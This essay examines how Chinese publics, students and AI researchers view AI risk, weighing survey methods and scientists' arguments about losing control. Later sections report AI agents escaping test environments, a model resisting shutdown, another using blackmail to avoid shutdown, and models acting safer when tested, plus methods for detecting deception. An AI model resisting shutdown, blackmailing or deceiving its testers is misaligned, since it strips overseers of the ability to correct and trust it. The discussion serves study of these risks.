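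An older survey, reported in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July 2021. It defined "strong AI" as AI that equals humans in every respect or surpasses them, which covers both AGI and superintelligence. Of the respondents, 68% said strong AI poses existential risks to humans. When asked to describe the risks in their own words, respondents most often worried that strong AI would be uncontrollable, and some also wrote about machines ruling or enslaving people.

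That answer is valuable because nobody had suggested it to the respondents. They wrote it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and the public debate that followed, so fear of uncontrollable AI existed in China before Western warnings about chatbots made headlines.

But the survey can't show how common that fear was. Zeng and Sun published the questionnaire online and shared it through the messaging app WeChat, including in groups of friends, so it mostly reached people connected to researchers and interested in the subject. About 29% of respondents worked in AI research or development. Most respondents also thought strong AI was a long way off. The most popular date for its arrival was 2050, followed by after 2120. A respondent could therefore consider strong AI an existential risk without being alarmed about any system likely to appear soon.

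Zhou, Ng and Tse reviewed the available polls in May 2024 and found that none had a fully representative sample, and that those on the most advanced AI were "not at all representative". The reviewers cautiously concluded that the Chinese public seemed to think that advanced AI could cause human extinction but that people could control the risk. This is a plausible summary of weak evidence. In the previous six months they had found only one new relevant poll, the one by The Paper.

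No later poll of the general public on this question appears to have come out in China, so the newest evidence is more than two and a half years old. It predates the escapes of AI agents from test environments in the summer of 2026 and Xi's call that July for AI to remain under human control, either of which could have changed people's minds.

In the United States, by contrast, pollsters ask regularly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is close to the 68% in the survey by Zeng and Sun, but the two figures do not show that the two publics are equally worried. The Chinese figure is five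 years older, comes from volunteers, and measures whether people think a risk exists, while the American one measures how concerned they are. A proper comparison would need the same question, carefully translated and put to representative samples in both countries.

### Two pictures of the same people

The 2021 survey shows how much the impression of public opinion can depend on which question is reported. Zeng and Sun also asked whether people should develop strong AI, and 77% said yes. A journalist who saw only this answer could report that Chinese respondents were eager to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and would miss that most of them also thought such machines might wipe out humanity.

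If both reports describe the same 1,032 people, the percentages correspond to 796 who wanted to develop strong AI and 706 who thought it posed an existential risk. These numbers add up to 470 more than the number of respondents, so at least 470 people, or 46% of the sample, must have held both views. The true share could be as high as 68%.

In response to a third question, about 69% of respondents said strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. By the same arithmetic, at least 380 people believed both that strong AI threatened humanity's existence and that humans could live with it in harmony. These beliefs are compatible if "poses a risk" means that a disaster is possible, but very hard to reconcile if it means that a disaster is likely.

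Two engineers might both want China to build strong AI and agree that it poses an existential risk. One thinks the danger is remote and expects governments to have good rules long before such a system exists. The other thinks disaster is quite likely but believes that foreign companies will build strong AI anyway and that China would be worse off without its own. They would give the same answers to both questions but would probably disagree about an international agreement to slow down. Both might also tell Ipsos that the benefits of the AI products they use every day outweigh the drawbacks.

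## Why high optimism in polls may hide concern

The title of *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* claims that most people in China expect AI to do good and that they do not fear disaster from it. Inferring the second claim from the first, and concluding that hardly anyone in China fears losing control of AI, requires five premises.

1. The people who answer online polls resemble the Chinese population.
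2. They tell pollsters what they think.
3. When they say AI does more good than harm, they are expressing hope rather than resignation.
4. They have in mind AI advanced enough to escape human control.
5. Someone who expects more good than harm from AI does not seriously fear it.

If any of these is false, the inference fails, though its conclusion could still be true.

### Good on balance and still frightening

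A nurse might think AI has a 95% chance of improving her patients' care and a 5% chance of escaping human control. She could truthfully tell a pollster that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and still be badly frightened by the 5% chance of losing control.

Survey answers about jobs also show that optimism and fear can coexist. Chinese and American respondents are 47 points apart on whether AI products do more good than harm. Yet about half of adult internet users in each country think AI might replace their jobs, according to S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). If the gap in optimism doesn't produce a gap in fear for jobs, we can't infer much from it about fear of losing control either.

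People may also be thinking of technology quite different from advanced AI. Ipsos asks about "products and services", which for most people in China means a chatbot or an app. Vivian Wang points out in the New York Times that Chinese companies have concentrated on practical uses and mostly give their models away, while many American ones talk about reaching AGI. In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) compares AI with the internet and the smartphone, and describes a four-year-old son who asks the chatbot Doubao about black holes. Wei also cites Chinese survey figures in which the most common worry, at about 46%, is that people who overuse AI will lose their own abilities. This is close to the danger of losing human judgement described in the *Qiushi* essay, but it has little to do with a system that resists being switched off.

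Answers change when researchers ask specifically about more advanced AI. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Chinese participants rated AI surpassing human intelligence as fairly risky, scoring it 40 on a scale where negative scores mean low risk and 100 is the maximum. But the score of 40 is only weak evidence, because they all gave misuse by criminals the maximum score, which suggests that very few people rated each statement.

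### Growth that came with technology

The simplest explanation of Chinese optimism is that technology has improved many people's lives. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and a network of 50,000 km in 2025. Mobile payments reached people who had never held a bank card. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggests that possible reasons include everyday benefits and a society used to rapid change. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai whom Vivian Wang interviewed, thinks consumers like AI because it already helps them.

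This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the optimism is sincere, but it is based on experience with trains and payment apps, which cannot pursue goals of their own. Someone can reasonably expect the next product to be as useful as the last without having any view on whether a far more capable AI would obey people. Bai added that even dangers such as unemployment still felt remote.

### Trust that the state will manage the risk

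Xinhua's third suggested explanation is stronger legal safeguards. People who think AI is dangerous can still be relaxed about it if they believe the government will keep it in check. This would fit well with the Concordia AI reviewers' tentative reading of the polls, which is that people thought AI could cause extinction but that humans could control the risk.

There is little direct evidence that high optimism in Chinese polls hides concern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys from many countries, describes a Thai study in which trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government itself. The same could be true in China, but trusting a government chatbot is very different from being confident that regulators could contain a rogue system. Some Chinese users doubt existing controls. Vivian Wang reported that a feminist group had tried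 and failed to get sexually explicit deepfakes removed from social media.

This kind of trust can also depend on people lacking information. Kostka (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, reports an experiment with 750 college students on the social credit system, which rewards and punishes citizens' conduct. Support fell significantly among students who learned of the system's potential for repression. Confidence in the state's control of AI might be just as fragile, since few people can know how well regulators would handle an AI system that deceived its testers.

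### The last bus

In *Boarding China's Last Bus*, an essay for Asterisk, Zilan Qian (2026) argues that much of what looks like enthusiasm for AI is fear of being left behind, and traces that fear to the layoffs of the 1990s. As China moved to a market economy, state-owned companies shed workers under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, an industrial city in the northeast, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Because their employers had also provided housing, medical care and schools, many families lost their whole way of life.

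Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in ten years. Officials described the restructuring as inevitable. Because some people were getting rich just as others lost everything, many concluded that those who failed had been lazy or slow. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join each new trend because they believe that whoever misses it will be left out for good. In Qian's account, the trend was learning English around 2000 and learning to code in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

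Qian cites survey results showing that 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% held both views. People have good reason to call a technology beneficial if they believe that it is coming anyway and that only those who master it will keep their jobs.

A survey by Tencent and Fudan University, published in August 2026, comes close to testing this. In *AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take jobs?"), Liu (2026) reports that 62% of respondents feared that people who understood AI better would replace them, while 54% feared losing their jobs to AI itself. Skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of anxiety, and 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. This is what we would expect if Qian is right, since people who fear falling behind should work hard to learn the tools.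 But learning the tools may also make people anxious by showing them how much of their work AI can do. Liu gives no sample size, and Tencent sells AI products.

Interviews also suggest that people can embrace AI while worrying about it. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing who lost his job, told the Associated Press that even if AI were a disaster that ended up replacing all humans, for now "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". In the same report, ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), the analyst Shujing He said that people who worried about being replaced were often eager to try AI businesses of their own. Local officials also seem to feel pressure to take part in AI. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the party secretary of Guangxi, a region of limited importance to the industry, as insisting that the region "cannot be absent" from AI.

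The last-bus argument seriously weakens the premise that favourable answers express hope, but it does not show that they hide a fear of losing control over AI. The fear Qian documents is of poverty and exclusion, and it is unclear how that fear is changing. In the figures Wei cites, concern about AI displacing workers fell from 60.5% to 39.4% in a year, whereas Sheehan describes a sharp rise over two years. Qian also accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who did well out of the 1990s.

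### Who answers

Online panels in China usually lean young, urban and educated. When Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people through the survey company Qualtrics in 2018, they set quotas to match China's internet users, but their sample was still younger and better educated. Weighting can correct for some of this, but not for the missing opinions of people who never go online.

Better-off people also have worries about AI. *Survey reveals job concerns in time of AI* (Zhou, 2026) reports that around 80% of parents with middling to high wealth were concerned about how AI would affect their children's employment. A more representative sample would probably contain fewer enthusiastic users, but not necessarily more people who fear losing control.

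Even a poll with a good sample can mislead readers who look only at the majority. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) compared attitudes to facial recognition, contact-tracing apps and social credit in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. It found a small but significant group of doubters whom earlier studies had overlooked. If 85% of Chinese adults like AI products, the other 15% still number well over 100 million people.

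### What people will tell a pollster

Self-censorship is hard to measure because people who hide their views may not admit it when asked. A list experiment instead asks people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, so they can count a sensitive statement without revealing their answer to it.

Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people worry that AI will escape human control. She randomly splits 1,000 people into two groups of 500. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and each person says only how many are true for them. Their answers add up to 700. The second group reads the same three statements plus "I worry that AI will escape human control", and their answers add up to 950. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should account for about 700 in both. The other 250 must come from the added statement,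 so about half of the second group is worried. If only 30% say so when asked directly, about 20% of people are hiding their worry.

Someone who answers "two" does not reveal which two statements are true. This protection fails for anyone who answers "four", so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them. The method is also imprecise. If individual answers typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, the estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 5,000 people.

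*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) used this method on political questions shortly after China removed its presidential term limit. The table compares answers to direct questions with estimates from the lists.

| Question | Asked directly | List estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 points |
| Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 points |
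| Supports removing the term limit, among those who took a side | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 points |

Other researchers' estimates for trust in national leaders or the central government range from 4 points, in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13, to 28 points in an online survey. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments online and found differences of 16 to 22 points. Self-censorship was highest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Three of those four groups are also common in online panels, so the panels may contain too many of the people most likely to adjust their answers.

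People may hide distrust for social reasons as well as out of fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who habitually adapt their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than people who don't, which suggests that expressing distrust breaks a social norm. Praising AI could have become a similar norm in China, where the government wants the technology to reach 90% of society by 2030. The experiments also partly support the explanation based on trust in the state, because about three-quarters of respondents trusted the central government even when they could hide their answer.

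### Whether AI is sensitive enough

None of these experiments was about AI, and the size of the bias depends on the subject. Whether a translation app does more good than harm is surely a less dangerous question to answer than whether Xi should be able to stay in office indefinitely. But even if respondents overstated their liking for AI products by the full 22.6 points, the 85% in the Ipsos poll would fall to about 62%. Assuming, as before, that half of China's adults are no keener than Americans would lower it to about 50%, still above the American 38%. Self-censorship and biased samples together are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two countries.

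Another reason to think people answer fairly candidly is that officials themselves talk about the dangers of AI. Xi told party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, urged local officials to be careful about how widely and how quickly they bring AI into industries that employ many workers. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, notes that no body this senior had called so clearly for slower adoption before. A respondent who admits to worrying about AI is therefore repeating something the leadership has said. In addition, 54% of respondents told Tencent and Fudan that they feared for their jobs, which they would be unlikely to do if all criticism of AI felt risky.

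This reply works for the question of whether AI is dangerous, but less well for whether the government can handle the danger, which is close to asking whether people trust the central government. Censors have also removed posts about self-driving car crashes, so people may reasonably doubt that every complaint is welcome. Self-censorship could also inflate reported concern, if some respondents say they fear losing control of AI because Xi has expressed that fear.

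### A survey that could separate the explanations

Pollsters could test all of these explanations in one survey that asks separately about today's products and about AI far more capable than humans. When asking about more capable AI, they could avoid the ambiguous words *shikong* and *anquan* and ask, "How likely is it that AI systems will one day act against people's instructions and nobody will be able to stop them?" Respondents would give a percentage and then say how much the possibility worried them. The table shows what the survey would need to add to test each explanation.

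| Explanation of the optimism | Addition to the survey | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that came with technology | Questions about how the respondent's family has fared since the 1990s | Families that gained most are the most optimistic, and the Pearl River Delta is more optimistic than the northeast |
| Trust in the state | Half the respondents suppose that companies alone are responsible for controlling AI | That half is much more worried, especially those who trust the government |
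| Fear of being left behind | "Would you still want to use AI if nobody else at your workplace did?" | Many who call AI beneficial say no |
| Unrepresentative samples | Interviews at randomly chosen homes, including those without internet access | Optimism is lower than in an online poll with the same wording |
| Self-censorship | Some respondents answer directly and others through lists | The two methods give different results |

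Parts of this design have precedents in China. Stanford SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* describes a 2020 survey in which University of California San Diego researchers asked 1,173 urban adults about their support for social credit and their trust in the political system. The lists would be the expensive part, since each one needs thousands of respondents. Pollsters short of money could use just two, one on fear of losing control and one on whether the government could prevent it. If people still put the chance of losing control close to zero when they could hide their answer, even when imagining unregulated companies, that would be good evidence that the Chinese public is as unafraid as it appears in the optimistic polls.

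## Surveys of Chinese students and AI researchers

Students and AI researchers have answered more detailed questions about advanced AI than the general public has. The most comprehensive student survey covers only two universities and dates from April 2024. Surveys of researchers are larger, but almost none show what those working in China think.

### Two elite universities

For *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited the students through each university's Treehole, an online forum open only to current students. Respondents gave their WeChat IDs to receive a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan, and the IDs prevented anyone from answering twice under the same account.

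A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But Treehole users chose whether to take part, so the real error could be larger. The gender balance is a smaller problem. About 60% of respondents were men, which Corvino and Li think is close to the true share, although neither university publishes it. Men were somewhat more optimistic than women, but even if half of the students at the two universities were women, adjusting for this would lower the share expecting more good than harm from AI by less than a percentage point.

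Most of the questions came from Western polls, especially one by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The term "transformative AI", which usually means AI that would change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, was hard to translate. Corvino and Li replaced it with "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), which is more familiar in Chinese but suggests the best models available at the time. A student could be relaxed about those models and still fear later ones.

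The table gives the students' answers, rounded, with the closest American figures that Corvino and Li cite.

| Question or statement | Yes or agree | Neutral or unsure | No or disagree | American adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Worried about AI's effects on their own life | 31% | 20% | 49% | 72% worried little or not at all |
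| Pause large-scale AI development for six months | 35% | 21% | 43% | 51% for, 25% against |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% | 70% for federal regulation, 21% against |
| AI will be safe without US–China cooperation | 26% | 14% | 61% | No close equivalent |
| Worried that AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% | 44% thought AI was likely to cause extinction |
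| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% | 67% thought this at least moderately likely |

The students were much more optimistic than American adults but similarly worried about their own lives. If 72% of Americans worried little or not at all, at most 28% worried more than that, compared with 31% of the students.

Support for regulation was the most lopsided result, but it is hard to interpret. To disagree, students had to say that the Chinese government should not regulate AI, in a survey that had collected their WeChat IDs. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the answers on regulation and cooperation both match official preferences, and that they could not easily control for students' fear of repercussions. It would help to know how many students also want the government to regulate something uncontroversial, such as bicycle sales. However, most Americans, who are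 under no such pressure, also want their government to regulate AI.

The 61% of students (60.7% before rounding) who rejected the statement that AI will be safe without cooperation between China and the US probably include some pessimists who think AI will be dangerous whatever the two countries do. At least 24% of the sample must have rejected the statement without being worried about a threat to the human race, since 64% did not have that worry. Perhaps these students expected the two countries to cooperate. Or they may have had lesser dangers in mind, which would be natural if the Chinese question used the broad word *anquan*.

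People can think something is possible without worrying about it, so the finding that 17% worried about a threat to the human race is compatible with The Paper's poll, in which 63% agreed that AI development might lead to loss of control.

### Second among AI's risks, last among threats to humanity

Corvino and Li also asked students for two rankings, which seem to conflict. Students ranked misaligned AI last as a likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them, existential risk received the second-most first choices, after surveillance or loss of privacy.

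The same beliefs can produce both answers. Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that nuclear war will wipe out humanity, a 2% chance each for pandemics, climate change and natural disasters, and a 1% chance for AI. She would put AI last on that list, but on the list of AI risks, the alternatives to extinction are things like misinformation and biased software. These are almost certain to happen, but nobody expects them to kill everyone, so she may well be more concerned about a 1% chance of extinction.

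Existential risk could also have come second even if few students were worried about it. Surveillance took 26.6% of first choices. If the list contained only the seven risks that Corvino and Li name, the other six shared 73.4%, so existential risk could have come second with as little as 12.3%. The 17% who were worried about a threat to the human race would have been enough. When Corvino and Li counted the full rankings instead of only first choices, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation, as one would expect if a minority feared it greatly and many others ranked it low.

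The two lists also used different terms. "Misaligned AI" covers only systems with the wrong goals, while "existential risk" from AI could also include misuse. American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them an almost identical question about extinction. AI's last-place ranking is therefore poor evidence that Chinese students are unusually calm about it.

### Who counts as a Chinese researcher

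Whether a survey classifies AI researchers by origin or by residence matters a lot. A scientist who grew up in Wuhan and works in California could count as Chinese in one survey and American in another. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) draws on a survey in which 265 AI researchers came from Asia but only 98 respondents lived there, so at least 167 of the 265 lived elsewhere.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which classifies respondents by where they took their first degree. The 2016 survey had separate results for China on when advanced AI would arrive, but not on how dangerous it would be. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent with a Chinese first degree expected machines to outperform humans at every task within 28 years, compared with 76 years for those with American first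 degrees.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, or 15% of those who received an invitation. It gives extinction results for Asia as a whole, not for China. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, compared with medians of 5% for both North America and Europe.

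This difference between continents may mean little, because changing the wording of the question moved the median by as much. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction from AI advances in general, and their median answer was 5%. They asked others about extinction caused by human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Another question asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region, while the median for "extremely good" was 15% among researchers educated in Asia and 10% elsewhere.

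Critics think the survey exaggerates fear everywhere. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If many sceptics also declined, the medians are too high, although Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found no large effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round with results still to come.

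### What researchers worry about most

AI researchers rarely name loss of control in answer to open questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, with a response rate of 7.6%. Asked for the one thing that most worried them, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, compared with 10.6% who named malicious use. The answers date from June and July 2024, though the paper came out in March 2026.

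O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate, but the results are compatible with Grace and colleagues' findings. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still write that deepfakes worry her most, just as the students could rank the same risk high on one list and low on another.

About 8% of the respondents who named a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China, and the questionnaire was available only in English. The paper does not report their answers separately. Even separate results would be hard to use, because only about ten of the Chinese respondents would have named existential risk if they resembled the rest.

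The newest expert study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has even fewer participants from Asia. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing other experts' answers. Of its 272 experts, 211 gave their region, and only 17 of those named Asia. An international expert consensus on AI risk can therefore contain very little Chinese opinion.

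### Researchers in China

Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey is old and used an open online questionnaire, but it is the only one here that asked scientists in China about existential risk. It included 63 people with honours from Chinese scientific associations or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Of these, 72% said strong AI posed an existential risk, compared with 68% of all respondents. Judging by the percentages, 61 of the 63 answered and 44 said yes, so two fewer yes answers would have nearly closed the gap.

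Their reasons resembled those of Western researchers who worry about loss of control. Some wrote that humans might be unable to constrain strong AI, or that it might compete with them for resources. Yet 79% of the honoured scholars wanted people to develop strong AI. Fewer than 5% of them thought that autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030, and 21% thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly.

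More recent evidence from China is anecdotal. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked about an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. One professor from China said that people on the Chinese social media platform Weibo did not think it was possible, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The professor took the idea more seriously, and predicted that once humans became the bottleneck in AI research, companies would try to remove them. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative. If the professor is right about Chinese companies, though, their engineers may think little about loss of control because they don't believe the AI they are building could escape human control.

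Researchers educated in China may also see international rivalry differently. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, with a response rate of 17%. On a scale from 0 to 3, those with Chinese first degrees rated the importance of reducing risks from US–China competition at 2.26 on average. Those with European first degrees averaged 1.59, and those with American ones averaged 1.90, which was not significantly different from the Chinese-educated group's average. The Chinese-educated group also trusted both Western and Chinese technology companies more than the American-educated group. This could make cooperation easier, but very few of the respondents worked in China.

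### Future engineers and officials

Corvino and Li expect many graduates of Tsinghua and Peking University to become influential. Engineers can gain influence quickly, and some of the students who answered in 2024 may already work for AI companies. Officials rise much more slowly. A student who was 20 that spring is unlikely to run a ministry before the 2050s, by which time experience may have settled many of the survey's questions. The survey is therefore more informative about the engineers of the next few years than about the officials who will supervise them.

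Those engineers may be somewhat less worried than their classmates. Tsinghua is the more science-focused of the two universities, and its students reported knowing more about AI but were less likely to think it would surpass human intelligence. Zeng and Sun found that people in AI were less convinced of an existential risk than people in other fields. Technical knowledge may not explain either result, since enthusiasts are also more likely to choose a career in AI.

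Much has changed since April 2024. In a September 2025 poll by news media and the social app Soul, 99.2% of participating university students said they used AI, and 65.9% said they instinctively turned to it first when they had a problem. Keen users were probably more likely to answer. *大学生使用生成式人工智能的特征、群组差异和潜在问题* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of 927 students, found that men, engineering students and those at research universities used generative AI more than others. Daily use could make AI seem harmless or persuade more students that AI will one day surpass them.

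The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 and Xi's call that July for human control may also have changed students' minds. Expert opinion can change quickly. In the 14 months between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

Repeating the student survey with the same wording would show whether students' opinions have changed. It would also be cheap, since paying 1,028 students 3 to 20 yuan each would cost at most about 21,000 yuan ($2,900).

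## How Chinese scientists argue about losing control of AI

Surveys measure how many researchers worry about AI but rarely record why. A few senior scientists in China have explained their reasoning in public. Some argue that a superintelligence might have no reason to protect people, that capable models will deceive their testers, or that AI will improve itself faster than people can supervise it. Others reply that these dangers are remote, or that current methods will not produce such systems.

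What these scientists tell Chinese audiences is the best guide to what they think. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of them, relies mostly on Chinese-language sources. Many are speeches at events in China that were not promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to have been meant to reassure foreigners. The essay also expresses a suspicion that some experts talk about safety mainly to look far-sighted, especially if they took it up recently and say little of substance. It therefore helps to know when each scientist began discussing safety and how detailed their arguments are.

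### No reason to protect people

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who ran the 2023 survey about a pause, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. In a March 2024 interview, he said an AI far more intelligent than people would see them the way people see ants. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute. MIRI compiled it to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI, so its selection leans towards people who are worried.

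The comparison with ants shows that Zeng's argument does not depend on a hostile AI. Road builders have nothing against ants, but they will pour concrete over a nest that is in the way. An indifferent AI would harm people only if it needed something they also need, such as land or electricity. The argument is therefore incomplete without competition for resources, which Zeng mentions only as something "many people believe".

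Zeng gave a fuller version of this argument to a People's Daily commentator, and China Daily published it in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). He assumes that a superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and that people would often be unable to understand its thinking. He argues that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could turn the difference into a catastrophe.

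Zeng also thinks the usual way of giving models human values, reinforcement learning from human feedback, will probably fail. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. It works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but someone who cannot follow a superintelligence's plan for a power grid can only rate how good the plan looks.

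Zeng's ideal is a superintelligence that develops its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of merely following rules people impose. But people who could not understand its plans would also struggle to tell whether its empathy was real.

Zeng's hope also assumes that machines will be self-aware, and Zhang Bo would rather they never were. Zhang, who helped found AI research in China and works at Tsinghua, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". According to Logogram, he thinks machines don't need self-awareness because their intelligence need not resemble ours. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

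Zeng concludes that developers should slow down. He signed the March 2023 letter in favor of a six-month pause, and explained why in an interview with Shen (2023) for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. He said generative AI was developing so fast that potential risks could become real within weeks, while few people in the industry talked about preventing them. Zeng thought six months was too short to think the risks through and guard against them, but much better than no preparation. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so people who consider superintelligence a fantasy could accept it too.

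### Models that deceive

In June 2025, Andrew Yao warned, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The South China Morning Post reported the remark, and MIRI quotes it alongside Yao's call for attention to "existential risks" from AI.

People deceive one another every day without threatening humanity, but deception by an AI could undermine the tests that developers largely rely on to judge whether a model is safe. If a model has goals that conflict with its developers' and knows it is being tested, its best strategy is to behave well until the test is over. The tests would then be least reliable for the most capable models, which could do the most harm, and a developer might release a dangerous system that had excellent test results.

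In July 2025 Yao, who works on the theory of computation, told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a large model will behave, which may be why developers depend so heavily on tests. Those tests are unreliable if the model can deceive its testers.

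Some evidence for Yao's prediction already exists. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, collects results from tests of American models. OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario in which it was about to be shut down. Other research found that some models behaved more safely when they were being tested.

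Testers designed the shutdown and blackmail scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Small tests can also miss the behaviour. At the 7% rate of resistance in the o3 experiment, a tester who ran it only ten times would have a 48% chance of seeing none.

People who are less worried can reply that testers are learning to detect deception. CAICT describes methods such as hiding a test inside a routine-looking task, monitoring the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, and misleading the model about whether it is in training, under test or in use. These methods may catch a model that deceives clumsily, but Yao's warning is about "sufficiently intelligent" models, which might realize they are being tested. His argument therefore depends on whether models' ability to deceive improves faster than testers' ability to catch them.

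### Self-improvement that outruns control

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued that AI already shows a capacity to improve itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He said that once AI is in charge of its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, but he had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before. The warning came from a single slide of his talk, and we can't infer from it what he told the Politburo.

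The danger depends on how quickly each generation of AI produces the next. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to check a new model for dangerous behaviour. The first model takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The second model then arrives after 18 months, just as the check on the first ends. The third arrives after 21 months and the fourth after 22.5, both before the check on the second ends. If every model took 12 months instead, each check would end six months before the next model arrived.

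A critic can therefore accept that AI helps to build AI but deny that the pace will keep accelerating. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or experiments may take just as long even when a cleverer system designs them. AI might also make the checks faster, but a laboratory in a race might still not carry them out. Zheng warned in his talk that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight and make systems harder to explain.

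Xue Lan of Tsinghua wants to rule out a way of developing AI whose dangers Zheng only described. In a July 2026 People's Daily interview, translated by Pekingnology, he said that if AI carried out the whole cycle of self-improvement without engineers, nobody could know how capable it might become, and that this was "a stage that must be avoided". A rule against this would be hard to write, because an engineer who approves every change without reading it is still formally involved, even though the AI is really in charge.

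Self-improvement might also begin long before AGI exists. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang Ya-Qin founded, has published on its website the text of a talk whose speaker expects AGI to take ten or even twenty years. The speaker also describes models that are starting to plan tasks, write code and work on their own next versions. If the speaker is right on both points, a distant date for AGI should not much reassure anyone who shares Zheng's concern.

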